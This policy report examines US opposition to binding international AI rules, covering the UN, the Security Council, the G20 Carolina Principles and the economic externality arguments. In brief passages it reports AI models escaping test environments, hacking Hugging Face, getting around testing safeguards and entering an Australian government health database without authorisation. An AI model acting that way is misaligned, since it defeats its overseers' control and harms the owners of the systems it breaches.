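# US opposition to binding international AI safeguards: governing AI through domestic agencies, and the criticisms

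## What the US position is and what it rejects

The United States government opposes binding international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that each country should govern AI through its own agencies and laws, and that American agencies can do so in the United States. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). President Donald Trump took the same position at the United Nations in September 2026 and added that the country would monitor AI through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

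A government that refuses treaties can still regulate AI heavily at home, or not at all. The administration also claims that national agencies applying national law are a sufficient safeguard, a view this report calls the domestic-agency position. The hardest problem for this position is cross-border risk, meaning harm in one country from an AI system built, run or misused in another. A handful of companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and people everywhere use them. According to Kratsios, more than three quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms log on from outside the United States.

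### What makes a rule binding between states

A binding international safeguard is an AI rule that states have a legal duty to one another to follow. States usually create such duties by treaty, which binds only the states that consent to it. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it, though presidents also conclude many binding agreements without that vote. A state that breaks the rule violates international law, and the other parties may demand that it stop and repair the damage. They may also suspend their own duties if the breach is serious, and may sue if both sides have accepted a court's jurisdiction. No international police force enforces these duties, and a rule can be binding whether or not anyone can detect or punish a breach.

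A non-binding commitment is a declaration, principle or pledge that carries no legal penalty if a government breaks it. It can still have some effect, because governments quote such texts at each other and negotiators borrow their wording for later treaties.

### Four kinds of international safeguard

People who argue about "global AI governance" often run together four arrangements that ask very different things of a government.

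The most demanding safeguard is a treaty with verification, in which states accept limits and let outsiders check that they keep them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for the material there. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested a similar agency for AI in the summer of 2023. Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that by the following spring even his own advisory body thought the idea premature. Part of the obstacle is technical. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that any agreement has to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were still working on the software and hardware needed for verification. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United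 Nations, 2025) is a machine transcript of that debate.

States can also agree on a prohibition without inspections, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. In September 2025, Trump promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the convention, as NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. For AI, the best-known proposal for a prohibition is the ban Guterres wants on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Bengio and some 200 others have asked for a wider set of "red lines".

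Technical standards are documents that set out how engineers define, measure or test something. Companies adopt them by choice until a law, contract or trade agreement refers to them, after which companies may have little choice. A government that wants no treaty can therefore still care a great deal about who writes the standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, the administration complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

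Incident notification is an agreed channel for one government to warn another of a serious AI event. It doesn't limit what anyone may build. It can be binding, like the convention that states signed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which requires them to report nuclear accidents whose fallout may cross a border. It can also be non-binding, such as a telephone line and an understanding about when to use it.

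When they go into detail, American officials have been less sweeping than the phrase "totally reject", which seems to cover all four. Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that, in the same appearance, he described an ongoing conversation about coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided where it would lead. Three months later, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had held talks on AI while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. What the administration firmly refuses, then, is an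 international body with authority over AI. Notification remains possible, and the administration wants to win the contest over standards.

### How an American agency gets its power

A US agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute, and these don't include a general power to stop things that look dangerous. It can use its powers through rulemaking or enforcement. In rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons, which then has the force of law. In enforcement, it investigates a particular company or person and brings a case before a court or an administrative judge. The case often ends in a settlement whose terms the company must follow for years.

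Courts can strike down the results of either. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This affects proposals to govern AI through existing authority, meaning a power that an agency already holds under a law not written for AI. Some of these laws apply easily to AI. Fraud law, for example, applies whether or not the swindler used a chatbot. Where it is less clear that a law covers AI, a judge will decide. An executive order cannot settle the question, because a president can direct how agencies use their powers but cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld.

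In mid-2025, the federal government relied mostly on existing authority to govern AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law establishing broad powers over the development or use of AI. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defence legislation. Agencies applied existing laws and studied whether they needed more, while the executive branch collected voluntary commitments from companies. Meanwhile, state legislatures passed their own AI laws, which Congress can override, or preempt, by legislating on the same matter.

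The timing of control matters as much as its source. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and works. The delay costs the company money and may keep patients from getting a treatment. With enforcement after the fact, a company can release a product without permission, and the government imposes penalties or orders only after a harm or violation. This adds little expense for the many products that hurt nobody, and fear of the penalty makes companies more careful beforehand. It works badly if the damage is larger than the company could pay for, or if the culprit is in a country whose courts will not cooperate. The Justice Department mainly enforces the law after the fact. Its lawyers prosecute crimes and sue, and they can sometimes get a court to halt conduct early, but they do not license AI models.

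In New Delhi, Kratsios also spoke of "smart updates to existing frameworks", of rules for particular uses and sectors, and of helping legislators build a national framework that would protect children and respect intellectual property, among other aims. The domestic-agency position concerns who should write the rules, so someone who holds it can still want many of them.

### From 2024 to February 2026

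The US was already reluctant to support new UN bodies before Trump's second term. In March 2024 Guterres's advisory body sent member states proposals that included a scientific panel to report every six months and give early warning of risks, a yearly high-level meeting on governance, a forum outside the UN for harmonising standards, and a global fund starting with $10 billion. The Biden administration replied in a confidential paper that it circulated to other governments and that Lynch obtained. Its officials wrote that any proposals for "new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". They doubted that a panel could reach consensus on technical questions. They wanted existing agencies to take up AI in their own fields, with the Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, looking at food security.

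The same administration had just drafted a non-binding resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and steered it through the UN General Assembly, with more than 120 countries as co-sponsors. Biden's diplomats were content for countries to reach a consensus at the UN, but the confidential paper was meant to keep the UN from becoming the centre of AI policy.

In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris, the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023. Vice President J.D. Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* cited the remark a year later. The Paris statement was non-binding too, so fear of legal obligation cannot fully explain the refusal.

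The Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many efforts by the UN, the G7, the G20, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and other international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct", or had come under Chinese influence. It recommended that American diplomats use their place in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that favour innovation and reflect American values, and did not recommend withdrawing.

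The plan is more open to common rules in its later section on export controls. It says allies should adopt American controls on AI technology. If they supply what the United States withholds, the United States should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The plan calls for groups of willing states to agree on these controls, without "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The administration therefore objected to rules that others would write or run, not to cross-border rules in principle.

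By September 2025 the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two ideas that the Biden paper had resisted. At a Security Council debate on 24 September, Kratsios said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said stand in the way of progress. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee during the same session, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and described the rejection as the President's own policy. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* contrasted Kratsios's position with the July Action Plan, which had aimed to counter China by leading inside international bodies, whereas Kratsios now wanted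 those bodies to matter less.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, disputed the American objection. He told NBC News that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into regulation, which would stay with sovereign states. He was right about the two new bodies, because a panel that writes assessments and a yearly conversation have no power to order anyone to do anything. But other speakers at the Council wanted more. According to the UN transcript, Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, and Guterres asked for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons within a year or so. Kratsios was rejecting proposals that governments had made, even if the new bodies did not reflect them.

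He repeated the rejection in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, telling the summit that AI governance "must be local" and that countries had no need to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Before the summit's declaration came out, some journalists concluded from this that the United States would apparently not endorse it (Common Dreams, 2026).

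The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration, which was released late on Saturday 21 February with China's support as well (Fortune, 2026). The Indian government's text, AI Impact Summit (2026), lists the USA as number 86 among the endorsers. (Totals vary with the date. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on that Saturday and 91 three days later.) The endorsement committed the US to little. In the declaration, governments "take note of" a series of voluntary frameworks, recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and promise to respect national sovereignty. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The declaration is close to symbolic, and the US endorsed it a day after Kratsios had dismissed symbolic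 efforts. Because the US had refused to sign in Paris, this suggests that the administration judges non-binding texts by their content and will sign one it finds harmless. Kratsios had also welcomed the summits' shift from talk of safety to talk of impact.

### What changed between the two administrations

Both administrations opposed new UN mechanisms for AI and worried that China would gain from them. The change of president did not end the contest Lynch described in 2024, in which the US preferred to let companies, academics and civil society share in governing the digital world and China preferred to leave it to states.

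The grounds for the refusal are new. Biden's officials based their "premature" objection on the lack of a "clearer understanding" of where existing agencies fell short, so evidence of a gap could in principle have answered it. Kratsios argued from sovereignty, which such evidence would not address. The Biden administration was also willing to be bound in at least one case. It signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI in September 2024, though signing alone did not make the United States a party.

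In 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and the Action Plan later described it as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation removed one of the federal government's few ways to learn about a model before release, in the same months that the government began telling other countries that national governance was enough.

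## The September 2026 dispute at the United Nations

The American refusal met its most public opposition in September 2026, much of it from American companies. Pressure had been building inside those companies since the summer. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

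In the second week of September, two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that rapid AI progress could end in human extinction. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly and open their laboratories fully to independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

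Trump answered on his Truth Social network on Monday 14 September. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, in a post quoted in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He added that his administration had already stopped AI people "from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and gave Amodei as his example.

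This was a broad claim about existing authority. The words "potentially bad" imply a power to step in before any harm occurs, which criminal law mostly does not give. The administration had acted against Anthropic, but the best-known instance was the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. That power concerns what the military buys, and the Justice Department does not hold it.

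The same warnings had the opposite effect in Oslo. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that his government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that he was in close contact with colleagues in other countries about AI and ready to discuss it at the General Assembly.

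### The leaders' call

Five days later Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, released a joint statement, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is less than a page long. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
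2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

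Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are plainly European: Norway, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries by the next day and listed the major AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

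Roytburg described the leaders as urging binding safety measures, but the word "binding" does not appear in their text. They wanted testing to be mandatory but didn't say who should mandate it. Congress or any other national legislature could meet the first request by passing a law, so a supporter of the domestic-agency position could accept it. Only the third request points towards states owing duties to one another, and in it the leaders asked UN members just to explore an idea. An institution with a right to verify would almost certainly need a treaty, so the Americans were right about where the proposal might lead. Still, what they rejected in September was much milder than some of the coverage suggested.

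### Trump's speech and the session of 23 September

Trump addressed the General Assembly on Tuesday 22 September. He called proposals for international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming. He said he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that official documents would now call it "super intelligence". On safeguards, he said, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." Rozen and Slattery (2026), in *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed*, interpreted this to mean that law enforcement would step in if necessary. That is a narrower promise than watching closely, since prosecutors usually begin with a suspected offence.

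The Security Council met on AI the following afternoon. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting because France held the Council's presidency that month. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council, which is responsible for peace and security, because AI spreads expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The Council can impose legal duties on every UN member, but the United States and the other four permanent members can each veto any such decision. This meeting was a briefing at which speakers sought to influence governments.

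Several of them wanted better warning of accidents. Altman called for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and for secure channels through which governments and companies could share information about safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and use a shared mechanism to report them. American officials have been more willing to discuss this kind of incident notification than other safeguards.

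Common standards also had wide support. Altman wanted shared ways to measure what frontier models can do and assess their risks. Amodei asked for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and would seek a single set of global standards. He told the Council that the companies' leaders were saying "in stark terms that it cannot be left to them" to prevent a disaster. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, carried his remarks.

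Amodei and Bengio went further than notification and standards. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that would let states verify what frontier models can do. His example resembles Trump's promise a year earlier of an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. Bengio wanted international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him calling catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control a threat that "none can contain alone".

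The fourth invited speaker, Clément Delangue, joined by video. He is the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. All four speakers agreed that AI's rapid development brings risks and regulatory challenges, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

The executives' testimony should be discounted somewhat. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the days since their leaders called for a slower pace. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, and Amodei also promised to slow down as much as safety required. Even a company that intends to slow down has a reason to want rules that bind its competitors, and a large company may also prefer rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But when Altman said that "the most important decisions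 cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", he was arguing against a position that left his company freer.

### Who refused, and who feared exclusion

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". He said international dialogue could continue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". He also offered America's "allies and partners" a share in the technology's benefits.

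Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, worried about the countries that such an offer might leave out. He did not oppose regulation, and he wanted humans to keep control over AI at every stage, including over how fast its capabilities grow. But he warned that if a few countries set the pace at the frontier and hold others back through restrictions, a safety agenda could become a way to shut those others out of the technology. Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted them made in open forums under the UN, as Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported.

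His complaint applies to American agencies deciding alone, because Pakistanis bear part of the risk and have no say. It would apply equally to a group of rich countries that wrote safety rules and then used them to decide who may buy advanced models. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a related charge when he warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged countries to promote open-source models.

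Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies lonely in insisting that American AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. That seems fair on the pace of development, but at least one unlikely country, Russia, took a similar position on who should make the rules. 尚 and 谭 reported that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted states to decide on controls at the national level, with any international dialogue kept between governments and run by consensus.

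On 24 September, the day after the session, Trump posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Ten days earlier he had claimed both criminal and regulatory power. Now he was relying only on the Justice Department, which has ample criminal power but little regulatory power.

### What the other governments did next

Some of the countries missing from the leaders' call soon joined a second text. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The United States did not sign, although the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

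The signatories cited the September call and the Security Council meeting. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive findings, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training. The governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

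None of this is legally binding, and dropping the international institution that the leaders had wanted to explore in September was a retreat. The signatories agreed instead to look into whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. Companies promised to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Governments that wanted more international cooperation than Washington did had ended up relying on domestic agencies to carry it out. Since this text leaves power with national regulators, the American objection can't be only that such texts take it away from them.

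### Why a national agency may do too little

Bengio's point that no country can contain the threat alone and Dar's that everyone bears the risk are part of a familiar economic argument about externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. A factory owner who pays for filters but doesn't breathe the smoke will install too few. If the smoke drifts over a border, the factory's government may also care too little, because the people breathing it don't vote there.

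Applied to AI, the argument is that a safeguard, such as a month of extra testing before release, mainly burdens the country where the developer is based, while the harm it prevents may occur anywhere people use or misuse the model. A national agency answers to a president, a legislature and courts at home, so it weighs the burden only against the harm prevented at home. It will therefore reject some safeguards that are well worth having for the world as a whole.

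Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safeguard costs 40, all of it at home, and prevents expected harm of 100 worldwide. (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.) The world's net gain is 60. If 30 of the prevented harm would have fallen at home, the agency weighs a benefit of 30 against a cost of 40 and declines to act. If 60 would have fallen at home, the agency acts without a treaty, and foreigners get protection worth 40 without paying for it. The agency acts when the home share of the prevented harm exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the total harm prevented, which is 40 per cent in this example.

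Domestic agencies will act for their own reasons where most of the harm is domestic, so the argument does not prove that they always fail. But they may still stop too early. Suppose that after the first safeguard a second is available, which also costs 40 but prevents only another 50 of harm, again with 60 per cent of it at home. The world would gain 10 from it, but the agency would leave it out because the benefit at home is only 30.

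American agencies often count only harm at home, and they do so under instruction. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, tells agencies to focus on effects on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The best-known example concerns climate change. During Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency began to count only domestic damage from carbon dioxide. Its central estimate of the harm from a tonne fell from about $50 to about $7, mostly because it left out losses abroad. The Biden administration went back to a global figure, so agencies can count harm to foreigners if political leaders want them to. But those leaders can also reverse that choice, and a treaty would make doing so harder.

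Some harm abroad also hurts American companies, because they sell there. A disaster would lose them customers, and foreign regulators can fine them. An agency that cares about the companies' profits therefore has some reason to care about harm to foreigners, at least in countries with money to spend or functioning courts.

The same framework applies in reverse to Dar's fear of exclusion, because the costs of a safeguard can cross borders too. Suppose a restriction costs 40, of which 30 falls on foreigners who lose access to a useful model, and it prevents harm of only 20, all at home. The agency counts only the domestic cost of 10 against the benefit of 20, so it imposes the restriction, and the world as a whole is worse off by 20. National control can therefore produce rules that are too strict or too lax for outsiders, who have no part in the decision in either case.

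### What a binding rule would add

In the example where only 30 of the harm falls at home, a government that adopts the safeguard loses 10. Critics can't fairly call it irrational for declining, and a treaty that only required it to accept the loss would be a bad deal. Other countries gain 70 from its safeguard, so they could pay it any amount between 10 and 70 and both sides would be better off. They could also offer safeguards of their own in return.

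In a hypothetical case, countries A and B each have their own developers. A safeguard costs either country 40 and prevents harm of 30 at home and 70 in the other country. These figures are also illustrative.

| | B adopts the safeguard | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the safeguard** | A gains 60, B gains 60 | A loses 10, B gains 70 |
| **A declines** | A gains 70, B loses 10 | No gain or loss for either |

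A and B both do much better if both adopt. But each saves 10 by declining, whatever the other does. This prisoner's dilemma is the best argument for a binding rule. A non-binding declaration leaves that incentive in place, whereas a duty with consequences, such as lost trade or the other side's withdrawal, can make a side that declines lose more than the 10 it saves.

By contrast, protection against some misuse of AI resembles what economists call a weakest-link public good, where the weakest effort sets the level of protection for everyone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with a low-lying island on which each resident builds the sea wall along his own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Similarly, a person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, and strict controls on all the others won't stop him.

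Now suppose that each country must pay 40 for safeguards, that the harm of 100 would be split equally between them, and that the safeguards work only if both adopt them. If both do, each gains 10. If only one does, it loses 40 and protects nobody. Neither country is tempted to cheat once it knows the other has acted, but each needs confidence that the other will act. Reliable information could be enough to provide that confidence, so the requests for verification and shared incident reports matter more here than penalties. A non-binding arrangement might work for this sort of risk, provided each country could see what the other was doing.

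The leaders' call, which neither the United States nor China has signed, solves neither problem. It can't change the two leading AI powers' incentives, and careful countries remain exposed because safety depends on the least careful one. The call and the Paris declaration are better understood as attempts to prepare standards and reporting channels that the two powers might adopt later.

### The reply that most frontier developers are American

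Defenders of the American position have a good answer to part of this. Most frontier developers are American companies, subject to American courts and agencies. If Washington makes them test a model properly before release, the model is safer for users in Nairobi and Karachi too. A treaty among 190 states would take years to negotiate and, on this view, would add little.

The reply is right about how much the United States could do alone. Suppose American developers cause 80 of the 100 units of expected harm, and the American safeguard prevents all 80 at the same cost of 40. Where harms from different developers add up, as with accidents caused by each company's own systems, the United States could remove four fifths of the risk without other countries' agreement.

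It does not address motive. To be worth 40 to the agency, the safeguard must now prevent at least 40 of the 80 in harm within the United States. Kratsios himself says that more than three quarters of the people on the leading American platforms log on from abroad. If harm were distributed in proportion to users, at most 20 of the 80 would fall in the United States, and the agency would reject the safeguard. The American share could be larger, because criminals may prefer rich targets, many of which are American. But the concentration of developers in one country makes the critics' argument more pressing, because everyone else then depends on a single government's choice.

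The reply is less persuasive, even about power, when safety depends on the weakest link. American controls would block access to the best models, but a determined attacker would wait for the next-best ones from other countries. The delay would still allow time for vaccines or software repairs, and its length would depend on how far ahead the Americans are. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, American action alone would address much of the risk for a while, and some extra testing would be unlikely to end the lead. If the lead is slim, caution puts it at greater risk, but American action alone also achieves less, and an agreement with China becomes more valuable. It is therefore hard to argue both that the lead is large enough to make other countries' safeguards unimportant and that it is too small to survive safeguards at home.

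The externality argument is much weaker for the very largest dangers. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If a safeguard costing 40 prevented a global catastrophe with an expected harm of 10,000, spread evenly over humanity, the American share of that harm would be 400. That is ten times the cost, so even a wholly selfish agency should adopt the safeguard. A government that believed Amodei's warnings would therefore have reason to act on them even if it cared only about Americans. Trump doesn't believe them, and has called the threat a "hoax". Much of the September dispute was therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, which a treaty cannot settle.

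The critics' argument is stronger for harms that are serious but limited and that fall mostly on people outside the United States. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the leaders' call, disclosed one such case on the day the Council met. An agent from OpenAI, an American company, had got into an Australian government database of health statistics. An American agency that considered only domestic harm would have found very little in this case.

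## The Carolina Principles and the argument for national regulation

On 1 and 2 September 2026, nearly three weeks before Trump's speech to the General Assembly, Kratsios and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, hosted the G20's ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. US officials persuaded the ministers to adopt the Carolina Principles, a text on how governments should regulate new technology. Of the texts that foreign governments can sign, it comes closest to the US position that domestic agencies should govern AI. The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, works by consensus and cannot compel its members to do anything. The United States took over its yearly presidency in December 2025 and promised to pursue prosperity "by limiting regulatory burdens", in a State Department note that appears in NE Global's *Washington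 takes the reins of the G20 for 2026*.

### What the ministers agreed

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains 24 aims covering research, bringing inventions to market, and adoption. It does not mention AI by name. The omission fits Kratsios's argument to the ministers that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", quoted in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report.

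Most of what the ministers agreed about regulation is in the part on adoption. They aim to:

- apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", so as to use the regulators' knowledge of their field and their powers of enforcement;
- confine new regulation to novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and fill gaps without duplicating protections;
- count the cost of delayed or forgone adoption when they weigh a rule;
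- promote standards that set a required result and leave the technical method open, including international standards;
- cooperate across borders by voluntary means.

They also agreed to revise rules that no longer fit the technology, which could mean tightening them as well as loosening them.

Neither the Carolina Principles nor the longer ministerial statement that the G20 (2026) released with them asks members to avoid creating new AI regulators. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development", a line that Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) repeated. Afterwards, The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, nevertheless said that the principles call for avoiding new regulatory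 bodies. The nearest passage asks members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technology, and leaves them free to take part in international discussions. Either the Americans dropped their request or other governments refused it. A member could therefore set up an AI regulator, or propose an international one, without going against the principles.

The principles were part of a larger package. In the ministerial statement, members said they would build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles, and also addressed intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Ministers also adopted the *G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), a list of aims for training workers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Lutnick calling the result "a historic moment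 of unity".

No government blocked the text, though some arrived with other priorities. Canada's delegation came to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg that a recent run of attacks by rogue AI models meant governments should prepare for such risks together. Lutnick's claim of agreement by "all 20 countries", in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), is slightly imprecise, because the G20 has 21 members and Trump had announced that he would not invite one of them, South Africa, to this year's leaders' summit. The ministers signed only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

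Earlier G20 texts had gone further on international governance. Leaders meeting in New Delhi in 2023 promised to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI", and the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto later judged that every member had complied. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi asked for "a global compact on AI", as Bhaumik reported in *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. Ten months later, India accepted a text that only allows for discussion.

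It is doubtful that the signatures mean much. Less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye signed the Norwegian and Finnish call to explore an international institution for AI, which did not contradict anything they had agreed to in September. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) described the consensus as a "fragile strategic detente", which may overstate it, because the governments did not have to give anything up.

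The principles now go to the G20 leaders for formal adoption. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 G20 Miami summit*, the leaders plan to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, outside Miami. Britain takes over the presidency for 2027, when Miliband wants to seek his single set of global standards. Britain backed the Carolina text too, and published the ministerial statement as *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026). The two positions are compatible as long as the standards stay voluntary. They would conflict if Britain followed the advice that Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, gave the G7 in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which was to make the standards enforceable. Britain would also need American consent, since any member can hold up a G20 text. The Next Web's *The US will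 ask the G20 not to build anything* pointed out that a communiqué that omits AI governance is already a win for those who think nothing needs governing.

### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

The administration had already collected signatures for a similar text, the "Declaration on AI Opportunity". Helberg announced on 25 June that 35 countries had signed it, as Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported. He was speaking at the second summit of Pax Silica, a State Department-led group of countries that cooperates on the chips, minerals and energy behind AI. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

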